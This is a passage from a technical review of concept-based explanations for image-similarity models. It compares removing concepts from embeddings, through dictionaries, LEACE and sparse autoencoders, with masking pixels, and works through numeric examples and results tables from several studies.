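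Rebuilding an embedding can distort a concept's importance, as the earlier example with embeddings (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1) shows. If the dictionary has no word for the third number, SpLiCE rebuilds image 1 without A as (0, 1, 0). The dot product falls from 2 to 1, so A appears to have an importance of 1. But the dot product is also 1 when image 1 is rebuilt with A, as (1, 1, 0), so removing A had no effect. It is therefore better to compare two rebuilt embeddings, one with A and one without, or to subtract the word's direction from the original embedding, as Roberts and colleagues do with theirs.

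Peirone and colleagues object that SpLiCE fits each image separately, and that text directions cannot fully rebuild image embeddings because of the modality gap. Their method, GRACE, trains one network for all images. It measures the cosine between the image and every word, then reduces the weights of words that add little, such as synonyms. A learned rotation adapts the word directions to the images without changing the angles between words. Training keeps the cosine between any two rebuilt images close to the cosine between the originals, rather than rebuilding each embedding exactly. Explaining similarity requires this property, because an explanation of the rebuilt score is useful only if that score is close to the real one.

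### Erasing a labelled concept with LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose et al., 2023) edits the embeddings of images labelled for whether a concept is present, so that no linear classifier can detect the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when images with and without the concept have the same average embedding. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least on average.

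The general formula stretches the space so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction, projects out the direction associated with the concept and then undoes the stretching. For a concept that is either present or absent, it reduces to another subtraction of a coefficient times a direction:

a′ = a − [m·Σ⁻¹(a − μ) / (m·Σ⁻¹m)] m

Here m is the difference between the average embeddings with and without the concept, μ is the average of all embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The formula would be an ordinary projection without Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. For example, if m is (1, 1) and the two entries are uncorrelated with variances of 4 and 1, the average squared change to the embedding is 1.6 with LEACE and 2.5 with the projection.

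LEACE makes a concept undetectable but doesn't fully remove it. It gives striped and plain garments the same average embedding. If half the training images are striped, the striped ones lose, on average, half of the original difference between the two groups' averages, and the plain ones gain the other half. If similarity is a dot product, the measured importance of the stripes would be about half of what full removal would give.

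The guarantee holds only for linear classifiers on the images used to fit the edit. The edit may also remove part of a correlated concept. Suppose 80% of the striped garments and 20% of the plain ones have long sleeves. The difference m then includes 0.6 times the long-sleeve direction, so erasing stripes also changes how the embedding represents sleeves.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Erasing the tube with LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, yet classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages separately for patients with and without the diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear classifiers, but it needs labels for both concepts.

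### Editing one patch inside the network

Another option is to intervene before the network produces its final embedding. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) does this in vision transformers with a method called CAAP. The method runs the network on a photograph and on a blank image, and stores the internal vectors from both runs. It then repeats the blank run, but inserts the photograph's vectors for one patch and its neighbours. CAAP uses the resulting class score as the patch's importance.

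CAAP inserts the vectors in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Patches of the same object exchange information early in the network, so a wheel's vector also includes information about the rest of the car. In later layers, the vectors also include more of the background, which would blur the map. In deletion and insertion tests on ImageNet, CAAP had the best combined result for three of the four transformers.

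CAAP explains a class score by measuring what a patch contributes when inserted, rather than what the image loses without it. One could replace the class score with the similarity to a second image, but the edit would still target a location rather than a concept, because the inserted vectors carry both the stripes and the red of a patch. Like deleting tokens, CAAP avoids putting black squares in the photograph but does not separate concepts that share a location.

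### Comparing the coefficients directly

An earlier paper from the same research group uses the dictionary to build a new similarity score. CSIM (conceptual similarity), which Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026) present in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, is the cosine between the two images' lists of coefficients:

CSIM = (u·w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

Here u and w are the coefficient lists of the two images. To explain the result, one subtracts w from u and looks for the concepts with the largest differences. One can also multiply each coefficient by a weight before comparing the lists. In the example with A and B, the lists are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and CSIM is 0.71. Giving A a weight of zero raises CSIM to 1.

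To test the weights, the researchers trained a dictionary of 100 directions on fashion photographs and kept 59 that they judged relevant. They compared pairs of garments from a different collection. They made a pair more similar by zeroing the weights of the concepts that distinguished the two garments, and less similar by keeping only those concepts.

| Garments compared | All 100 concepts | 59 chosen concepts | Distinguishing concepts removed | Only distinguishing concepts kept |
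|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and plain | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| V-neck and crew neck | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Floral and striped | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Long and short sleeves | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Slim and pleated | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

All the scores moved in the intended direction, but removing the neckline concepts barely raised the similarity of garments with different necklines. The researchers suggest that patterns and other features dominate those comparisons. The chosen directions may also have captured only part of the neckline.

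Explanations based on CSIM apply to its own score, not the encoder's. CSIM leaves out whatever the dictionary failed to capture and treats the directions as perpendicular. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors that rebuild both embeddings exactly, CSIM equals the ordinary cosine. Otherwise the two scores can differ, and changing a weight shows how CSIM would respond, which may not match how the original system would respond.

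Another test shows that the dictionary can miss colour. Turning a fashion photograph grey hardly changed its coefficients, leaving it with a CSIM of 0.997 to the original. The researchers attribute this to the embeddings themselves. Whatever the cause, subtracting concepts from this dictionary could not show how much red contributes to a match. Running a greyscale copy of the image through the encoder and scoring it with the ordinary cosine would at least show whether colour matters to the encoder.

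### What separate coefficients offer and what they cost

Separate coefficients can distinguish the encoder that matches a red striped shirt by its stripes from the one that matches it by its red color, which masking could not do. If each encoder has a dictionary with clean directions for the two concepts, subtracting the stripes lowers the first encoder's score by 0.25 and leaves the second's unchanged, while subtracting the red does the reverse.

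Unlike masking, removing a concept from an embedding requires access to the embeddings. The training images also determine which concepts can have a direction. A dictionary learned from shirts may have no direction for trucks, although the CSIM dictionary transferred well from one fashion collection to another. LEACE and concept activation vectors also require labels, and SpLiCE requires a link to a text encoder.

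Subtraction also produces no edited image to inspect. Roberts and colleagues propose using diffusion models to generate images from the edited embeddings, as DiDAE does, but those images depend partly on what the diffusion model fills in.

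## When removing one concept from an embedding changes others

Concepts that share no pixels can still overlap in the embedding. Two concept directions overlap if they are not perpendicular, which means that moving an embedding along one also moves it partly along the other. An embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so some directions in a dictionary of 1,500 must overlap.

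### Credit for a concept that only one image contains

Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Image 1 contains both concepts, so its embedding is A + B = (1.6, 0.8). Image 2 contains only B, so its embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the two embeddings is 1.6.

Subtracting A from image 1 leaves B, and the dot product falls to 1.0. Image 2 has no A to subtract, so the importance of A is 0.6, even though only one of the images contains it. The importance of B is 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6. The two importances add up to 3.2, twice the score, so the completeness rule holds and checking it would not reveal the problem.

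The credit for A comes from its overlap with B. If image 1 has the coefficients uᵢ and image 2 the coefficients wⱼ, their dot product is a sum over every pair of concepts:

a · b = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ wⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

In the example, B in image 1 and B in image 2 contribute 1.0, while A in image 1 and B in image 2 contribute 0.6. Removing A from image 1 removes the 0.6 contribution. A positive importance may therefore show only that the concept in one image resembles something else in the other, not that both images contain it.

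Slight overlaps can matter if there are many of them. Suppose A has a cosine of 0.05 with each of 30 concepts in image 2, all with a coefficient of 1. Removing A from image 1 then lowers the dot product by 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If image 2 instead contained A and no concepts that overlapped with it, the drop would be 1.0. Overlaps with different signs would partly cancel.

The choice of edit also matters more when concept directions overlap. The table compares subtraction with projection and with Ortho, the edit from the previous section that preserves an embedding's dot products with the other concepts.

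| Edit to image 1 | Edited embedding | Dot product with image 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Project A out | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Ortho, keeping the dot product with B | (0, 2) | 1.60 | 0 |

Projection removes everything along A, including the part of B that lies in that direction. It also changes image 2, which doesn't contain A but has a dot product of 0.6 with it. Editing each image in turn therefore gives A an importance of 1.92, more than three times the result from subtraction. Ortho causes no drop when it edits image 1, because it lengthens the embedding to keep the dot product with B at 1.6. But it changes image 2 to (0, 1.25), which lowers the score to 1.0. A then has an importance of 0.60, the same as with subtraction, but all of it comes from editing the image that lacks A.

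A has an importance of −0.11 under cosine similarity because subtracting it makes the two embeddings identical, as in the earlier example with perpendicular directions.

### The truck and the car

Roberts and colleagues made collages of four small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of objects and animals, and trained a dictionary with one direction per class. Two of the collages had two classes in common and differed in the other two. Removing the truck from one collage lowered its similarity to the other, which contained a car but no truck. The researchers attribute this to features that trucks and cars share, such as wheels, windows and a chassis.

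They report a similar change when the truck is removed in other ways, including masking. The truck had its own quarter of the collage, so a mask could hide it without covering anything else. The overlap therefore can't come only from the dictionary, and the encoder probably represents trucks and cars similarly. The score does drop, but the name "truck" is misleading because it implies that both collages contain one.

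A finer dictionary could attribute the similarity to the features the images share. Suppose three perpendicular directions represent wheels, a cargo bed and a car roof, in that order. A truck has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a car has (0.8, 0, 0.6), so their dot product is 0.64. If the dictionary has one direction for trucks and another for cars, each gets an importance of 0.64. If it has the three finer directions instead, wheels get 1.28 and the other two get zero. Both explanations satisfy completeness, but only the finer one identifies wheels as the shared feature.

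Roberts and colleagues say that their ten-direction dictionary exaggerated the problem, since a dictionary would normally be much larger. They still expect similar overlap in practice, because it is hard to choose the right number of concepts. They therefore excluded concepts found in only one collage from their test of how removal affects similarity.

### Concepts that occur together

A dictionary learns from examples, so it may not separate concepts that always appear together. If every striped shirt in the training images has long sleeves, one direction can represent both properties without making the reconstruction worse. Using one direction instead of two also takes fewer coefficients, which training favors because it encourages sparsity. Subtracting that direction then removes the long sleeves along with the stripes.

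In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how strong such a correlation must be to cause problems. They studied two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so their results apply only indirectly to images. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To make two concepts more correlated, they repeated sentences that combined them, such as positive sentences about science.

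Several kinds of sparse autoencoder were trained on the models' internal vectors and compared with linear classifiers trained directly on the labels. For each concept, an autoencoder's score was the strongest correlation between the label and any one direction's coefficient, and these scores were averaged over the concepts. The classifiers identified the concepts better than any of the autoencoders until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9.

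Scores for the classifiers and one type of autoencoder were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Scores for another type, which learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, were steady even when the two concepts were completely correlated. For images, the equivalent would be training on pairs such as a dress before and after recolouring. This requires edited or carefully matched photographs, so the difficulties of isolating a change in pixels still apply.

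### Split and absorbed concepts

Mueller and colleagues found that most directions were sensitive to only one concept, but that each concept was spread over many directions, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. A classifier generally kept improving at recognising a concept until it used about ten directions.

When a concept is split across several directions in an embedding, removing one direction removes only part of the concept. If stripes contribute 0.20 to a similarity score and ten directions carry equal shares, removing one lowers the score by 0.02. Someone who tested only that direction would conclude that the stripes hardly matter. Removing all ten together shows the stripes' full contribution, provided that one can find them all and that none also represents something else.

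The fashion dictionary of Roberts and colleagues may split stripes across two directions, one they named "stripes" and another they describe as "striped long-sleeve shirt". Subtracting the first from the embedding of a long-sleeved striped shirt may leave some information about the stripes in the second. Subtracting the second may also remove information about the sleeves.

Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a specific direction encodes part of what a general one would otherwise represent. A dictionary might have directions for "striped" and "zebra". Since zebras are always striped, the zebra direction can include the stripes, and the coefficient for "striped" can then be zero in every zebra photograph. Sparsity encourages this because it leaves one fewer nonzero coefficient. Subtracting "striped" from a zebra's embedding would then change nothing, and the stripes would seem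 unimportant even if they were the main reason the zebra matched a striped shirt.

### Identifying a concept and changing it alone

A direction that reliably identifies a concept may still be a poor way to change it. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing one coefficient and observing the effect on the model. For each concept, they took the direction that best identified it and set that direction's coefficient to five times its highest value in the training data. They also added back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could affect the result. They then used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

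They define the selectivity of a direction as

selectivity = change in the target concept / sum of changes in the other concepts

where each change is an absolute change in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives a concept. A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. The four labels have eleven possible values in total, such as "past" or "fantasy", and the sum leaves out other values of the target's own label. An edit that changed every value equally would therefore score between 0.11 and 0.14.

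The table gives the average selectivity for three kinds of autoencoder, with the best concept in brackets. "Weak" and "strong" refer to correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 between two concepts in the training data.

| Autoencoder | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.67 (0.85) |
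| Trained on differences | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.36 (0.83) |

All the averages are above the level for an indiscriminate edit but below 1. Steering usually had the intended effect on the target but also changed several unrelated concepts. Mueller and colleagues had expected it to leave unrelated concepts unchanged, because most directions had appeared to represent only one concept.

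Strong correlation between the two concepts made selectivity clearly worse in only one of the six comparisons, Top-K on Pythia, so correlation can't explain most of the side effects.

Interactions between directions can't explain these side effects either. Mueller and colleagues steered two directions at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. But effects can add up even when concepts overlap. In the example with A and B, removing A from image 1 lowers the dot product by 0.6, removing B lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by exactly the sum, 1.6. Additivity therefore isn't evidence that removing one concept leaves the others unchanged.

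Subtracting a concept from an image's embedding probably has smaller side effects than the language-model edits Mueller and colleagues tested, for two reasons. Setting a coefficient to five times its maximum is a much more drastic change than setting it to zero. A language model also processes the edited vector through its later layers, where new side effects can arise, whereas a similarity score depends directly on the edited embedding. Mueller and colleagues also used simple generated sentences with only four labelled concepts. Their study still shows that a concept's direction can pass a recognition test and fail an editing test, so an image dictionary needs both tests.

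### Dictionaries that differ between runs

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different dictionary. Peirone and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Roberts and colleagues also list stability as a concern and try to address it by using embeddings from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

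A concept's importance can change between runs even if its own direction stays the same. Suppose a second run again learns A = (1, 0) but replaces B with F = (0, 1). Image 1 is now 1.6A + 0.8F, and image 2 is 0.6A + 0.8F. Both dictionaries rebuild the two embeddings exactly with at most two directions per image, so an autoencoder whose only constraint is that limit could learn either.

| Dictionary | Importance of A | Importance of the other direction | Sum |
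|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| A and F | 1.92 | 1.28 | 3.20 |

A's importance more than triples, and A becomes the main reason for the match, because the second dictionary represents part of image 2 as A. Comparing two runs therefore requires checking both whether they learned the same direction for stripes and how much importance they give it for the same pair of images.

### Concepts that do not fit on a line

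Subtracting a concept from an embedding assumes that the concept is a direction and that an image contains more or less of it. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that recent work, including *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), questions this assumption. A concept manifold is a curved line or surface in embedding space that represents a concept's possible values. Roberts and colleagues regard straight directions as a first approximation, which may miss abstract or relational similarities.

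Hue is a natural example because it runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Suppose an encoder places red at (1, 0), yellow at (0.50, 0.87) and orange halfway between them on the circle, at (0.87, 0.50). A dictionary with directions for red and yellow represents orange as 0.58 times red plus 0.58 times yellow. Subtracting the red part from the embedding of an orange shirt leaves (0.29, 0.50), a weaker yellow.

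If two shirts are the same orange, their dot product is 1, and red and yellow each get an importance of 1. The explanation then attributes the match equally to two colours that neither shirt has. The numbers are correct for this dictionary, but a reader would not learn from them that the shirts match because they are orange.

Coefficients for individual objects also fail to capture relations between them. A list of coefficients for dogs and trucks is the same whether the dog is to the left or the right of the truck, so a dictionary would need another direction to represent their arrangement.

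### Colours that belong to objects

A list of concepts also doesn't show which properties belong together. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. If the embedding were just the sum of the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, the two pictures would have identical embeddings. Concept binding is the task of keeping each colour with its shape.

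In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) examined this in synthetic scenes with two objects. They estimated a component for each concept, such as red, by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contained it. They did the same for each object, defined as a combination of concepts such as a red cube. When they took the objects' positions into account in one set of scenes, the concept components explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings and the object components explained 84%. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about combinations that the separate concepts don't capture.

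They then subtracted all the concept components or all the object components from each scene and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. As a control, they subtracted components with shuffled identities. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for CLIP's image embeddings.

| Subtracted from the embedding | Accuracy for concepts | Accuracy for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
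| Concept components | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object components | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled concept components | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled object components | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the concepts left a linear classifier almost unable to recognise colours and shapes, but the classifier could usually still recognise objects, such as a red cube. A red cube is red by definition, so the embedding still contained the colour as part of the combination, even though the edit had removed red as a separate property.

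An untrained network showed a similar pattern. Subtracting the concepts reduced its accuracy from 0.76 to 0.06 for concepts, but only from 0.71 to 0.66 for objects. The method probably explains much of the loss for concepts, because subtracting averages makes the average embeddings with and without a concept more alike, which hides the concept from linear classifiers, as with LEACE. So the results are better evidence of what the edit leaves behind than of anything CLIP has learned.

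Subtracting a concept from an embedding can understate its importance if a combination that includes the concept is left behind. Suppose an embedding is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, for red, cube and the combination "red cube". The embeddings of two pictures of a red cube then have a dot product of 3. Subtracting the red vector from one of them lowers the dot product to 2. Painting the cube blue in one picture instead lowers it to 1, because this replaces both the red vector and the "red cube" vector. The pixel edit therefore makes the colour appear twice as important as the embedding edit does.

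One can also edit the combination in the embedding by subtracting the component for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube. Uselis and colleagues found that such edits worked well for CLIP. In one set of scenes, embeddings edited with components averaged over whole scenes always retrieved the intended scene. On a more difficult set with DINOv2, another image encoder, retrieval accuracy was 0.76 when they took position into account and 0.48 when they didn't.

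This approach needs example pictures of every combination. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embeddings from lists of concepts, then tested them on combinations they hadn't seen. The predicted embeddings usually had the right colours and shapes, but accuracy for objects never exceeded 20% with image encoders. Models they trained from scratch on enough synthetic combinations did learn a simple rule that worked for new ones. The rule combined concepts by multiplication as well as addition, so a dictionary that only adds directions couldn't express it.

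### Different vocabularies, different importance

Peirone and colleagues removed the same kind of concept under two decompositions, SpLiCE and their own method, GRACE. They took pairs of videos from ConVisBench, a collection with human ratings of video similarity, and computed each video's concept weights with both methods. They then set one concept's weight to zero, rescaled the rest and recomputed the similarity. The similarity dropped significantly with SpLiCE and hardly changed with GRACE.

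Peirone and colleagues explain that SpLiCE puts most of its weight on a few concepts, whereas GRACE spreads it more evenly. They consider GRACE's stability an advantage because the videos still shared their location, main subject and objects after the edit. The comparison uses selected examples and simulates an error in recognising a concept. Stability is harder to interpret when the goal is to measure a concept's importance, because a score that barely changes can mean either that the concept didn't matter or that other words still represent it.

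Suppose a video's content is 60% cleaning and 40% kitchen. One method gives "clean" a weight of 0.6, while another splits that weight equally among "clean", "scrub" and "mop". Setting "clean" to zero removes all the cleaning under the first method. Under the second, "scrub" and "mop" still have weights of 0.2 each, and "kitchen" has 0.4. Rescaling changes these to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so cleaning still makes up half of the video's content.

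GRACE's vocabularies contain many such near-synonyms. In an analysis of its image version, Peirone and colleagues grouped a 15,000-word vocabulary into 120 clusters of related concepts, one of which included "kitchen", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". The 25 strongest concepts for a class typically came from 16 different clusters, so several repeated the same idea. Without the part of GRACE that reduces repetition, the top 25 came from only nine clusters. Removing a whole cluster would better test whether the kitchen matters.

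### Explanations that do not reproduce the model

Even a concept dictionary with sensible names can explain the model poorly. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call an explanation faithful if a person could use it to work out the model's output. Their test multiplies each concept's strength in an image by its stated importance, adds up the results and compares the total with the model's output.

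Kumar and Ahuja applied the test to seven methods that find concepts without labels, using a ResNet-50 that classified photographs and five concepts per class. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn the explanation's prediction into the model's. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, at 0.195. HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' method, had an error of 0.384, although it predicted the same top class as the model 99.7% of the time. The other five had errors between 0.426 and 0.932. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

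They also object to testing explanations by deleting concepts. Setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the whole concept and may affect others. The edited vector may also be off-distribution, where a network can behave unpredictably. The first two problems apply directly to subtracting concepts from an embedding. Unpredictable behaviour is less of a risk for a similarity score, because no further layers process the edited vector.

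Zero is also an unusual coefficient for some concepts. Every photograph of a shirt shows some contrast with its background, so a shirt with none is unlike the encoder's usual inputs. Kumar and Ahuja note that averaging over the values a feature could take is more accurate but takes a lot of computation. For a dot product, the average is easy to compute. If image A is (3, 4), image B is (4, 3), and the average coefficient for the first concept is 2, replacing 3 with 2 lowers the score from 24 to 20. The concept's importance is therefore 4 relative to the average image, compared with 12 relative to zero.

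Their study covers classification, facial attribute recognition and age estimation, but not similarity. When similarity is a dot product, the contributions from a dictionary that reconstructs the embeddings exactly add up to the full score (completeness), even if the dictionary's entries mix concepts. Faithfulness in this sense is therefore a separate requirement from isolating concepts.

### Larger dictionaries and perpendicular directions

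The usual answer to the truck and car problem is a larger dictionary, with separate directions for wheels and windows. Peirone and colleagues provide some support for this. The rank correlation between their similarity estimates and people's ratings of the videos rose from 0.42 with 79 concepts to 0.51 with 343 and 0.56 with 2,139.

But a larger dictionary also leaves more room for splitting and near-synonyms. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, the faithfulness of sparse autoencoders rose at first as the number of concepts increased, then fluctuated. Roberts and colleagues' importances stopped predicting the similarity score when the dictionary reached 2,000 directions, as the next section describes.

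Another solution is to force the directions to be perpendicular. Projection and subtraction then agree, and no concept is credited for its overlap with another. However, the dictionary can't have more directions than the embedding has numbers, and the directions may no longer match what people mean by the concepts. The directions in the dictionary with A and F are perpendicular, yet that dictionary still detects A in an image that contains only B. Trucks and cars both have wheels, so making their directions perpendicular would make at least one direction describe its object less accurately.

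GRACE uses a weaker constraint, allowing only a rotation of the word directions. This prevents the fitting from mixing concepts further, but "clean" and "scrub" overlap as much after the rotation as before. When Peirone and colleagues allowed any linear map instead, the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original model's choices slightly more often, but the concept weights agreed less with people's ratings.

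### Reserving a dimension during training

The most direct solution is to train the encoder so that one dimension represents only the chosen concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, did this with small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first dimension with the penalty

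penalty = 1 − z · v

where z is the colour's internal vector, scaled to length 1, and v is the direction reserved for red. The penalty is zero when the two point the same way. Another term kept the vectors for different colours from crowding together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples needed a label.

Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from a colour's vector while the network is running. Ablation permanently sets the weights for the red dimension to zero. The table shows how much each edit increased the squared error in the reconstructed colours. A network that always output medium grey would have an error of 0.25 for red.

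| Training | Edit | Red | Cyan | Lime and purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red attracted to its dimension | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red attracted to its dimension | Ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Other colours also pushed away | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other colours also pushed away | Ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When training had only attracted red to its dimension, ablating that dimension destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel, so the network had probably represented it with negative values in the same dimension. Suppression left cyan intact, which suggests it acted only on vectors pointing towards red. Subtracting red in a sparse autoencoder that allows no negative coefficients would also leave cyan intact, because cyan's red coefficient would be zero.

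When training pushed all colours away from the red dimension while still attracting the labelled reds, ablation removed red and left cyan unchanged. The researchers trained each design 60 times and chose the models behind these figures partly for their selectivity. Suppression also reduced the accuracy of colours close to red, in proportion to the square of their similarity to red, so the removed concept had a gradual boundary.

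The method can't explain an existing similarity system, because reserving a dimension requires retraining the encoder, and the importances would then describe the retrained encoder. It suits a company that is building an encoder and already knows which few concepts it will need to remove, such as the background in product photographs. The experiments involved only single colours, so it is not yet known whether the method would work for stripes or wheels in a large vision model.

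## What happened when both were tried on the same images

Roberts and colleagues made the most direct comparison of pixel and embedding edits for image similarity in a preprint from July 2026. They removed concepts from the same images in both ways and measured how far each edit moved the embeddings away from those of real pictures. Subtracting a concept direction moved them less than any of six pixel fills did. But a weak edit also stays close to the real embeddings, so this result is weak evidence that subtraction assigns credit to the right concept.

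### Collages with one concept in each quarter

The test images were the CIFAR-10 collages from the truck and car example. For each one, Roberts and colleagues enlarged four photographs from 32×32 to 112×112 pixels and arranged them in a 2×2 grid, making an image of 224×224 pixels. The concepts were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the researchers knew which concepts each image contained and could remove one by covering its quarter.

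The experiment used six encoders: DINOv2, DINOv3, SigLIP, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. For each encoder, three kinds of sparse autoencoder, with ten directions each, were trained on 2,000 random collages. Each class was then matched with the direction whose coefficient best predicted whether the class was present. For the original encoders, these predictions were 90% to 99.8% accurate. If every collage shows four different classes, always answering "absent" would be 60% accurate, so the directions clearly detect the classes.

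The preprint's main text describes one photograph per class, but its appendix describes ten. With one per class, there are 210 ways to choose four photographs and 24 ways to arrange them, which gives only 5,040 possible collages. If the training and test collages used the same ten photographs, about a third of the test collages would be exact copies of training collages, and a "truck" direction would only have to match one picture of a truck. With ten per class, there are more than 50 million possible collages, and the direction has to match pictures of ten different trucks.

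For the pixel edits, the researchers filled one quarter of each collage with black, grey, white, random pixels or the quarter's average colour, or blurred it heavily. For the embedding edit, they subtracted the matching concept. They did this for 2,000 collages and repeated the experiment 20 times.

### Distance from real embeddings

The comparison used two measures of how much an edit disturbs the embeddings. One, the 1-Wasserstein distance, compares the whole set of edited embeddings with the originals. It pairs each edited embedding with an original so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then takes that average. If the set doesn't change, the distance is zero. The values depend on the scale of an encoder's embeddings, so they can only be compared within one encoder.

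The other measure is an off-distribution score based on nearest neighbours. It scales all embeddings to length 1 and finds how far an original embedding usually is from its closest neighbour among the originals. It then finds how far an edited embedding usually is from its closest original. A high score means the edited embeddings lie where the encoder puts few or no real collages.

| Encoder | Distance: black | Distance: blur | Distance: subtraction | Off-distribution: black | Off-distribution: blur | Off-distribution: subtraction |
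|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Vision transformer | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 0.76 |

Subtraction had the lowest off-distribution score for every encoder, 15% to 39% below the best of the six fills. Its advantage in Wasserstein distance was smaller and almost disappeared for DINOv3. No fill was best for every encoder. Heavy blur disturbed DINOv2 and DINOv3 the least, but it moved the embeddings of ConvNeXt and the vision transformer further than any other fill. Random pixels had the highest off-distribution score for four of the six encoders, reaching 2.55 for SigLIP.

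The researchers also adjusted the embeddings so that the cosine between two collages followed the share of concepts they had in common. Subtraction again scored lowest for every encoder. For DINOv2, its distance was 0.24 and its off-distribution score was 0.52, compared with 0.34 and 0.95 for blur.

The comparison was repeated on VITON-HD, a collection of fashion photographs, with dictionaries of different sizes. The pixel edits changed the 10% of pixels where a concept's heatmap was strongest. With small dictionaries, pixel edits stayed closer to the real embeddings. With about 200 or more concepts, subtracting the concept from the embedding did better on both measures, averaged over the encoders.

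Roberts and colleagues explain that a larger dictionary can represent finer features than a small one, which has to use broad concepts. Subtracting a finer feature usually changes less of the embedding, but the pixel edit covers a tenth of the image whatever the size of the dictionary. The crossover at 200 concepts therefore depends partly on how much of the image is masked, and masking 5% of the pixels would probably have moved it higher.

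### Why a weaker edit scores better

Edits that change little score better on both measures, and an edit that changes nothing gets the best possible score, zero. The Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the average length of the edit, because one of the allowed pairings matches each edited embedding with its own original.

A simple model of the collages shows how this can mislead. Let each embedding be the sum of four perpendicular concept vectors of length 1. Removing the truck completely leaves the sum of three vectors, which is at a distance of 1 from the nearest real collage because every real collage has four pictures. The table compares this with an edit that removes only half of the truck.

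| Edit | Wasserstein distance | Distance to nearest real collage, after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the truck removed | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Whole truck removed | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Removing the truck completely is the correct edit for measuring its importance, and it has the worst (highest) scores. Subtraction may score lower because it avoids the side effects of a fill, because it removes less of the truck, or for both reasons.

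Roberts and colleagues recognised that their pixel edits were severe, making the covered picture completely unidentifiable, so they varied the strength of each edit from 0.1, which preserves most of the picture, to 1.0, the strength in the main experiment. They plotted the scores against those for full subtraction, but drew no numerical conclusion.

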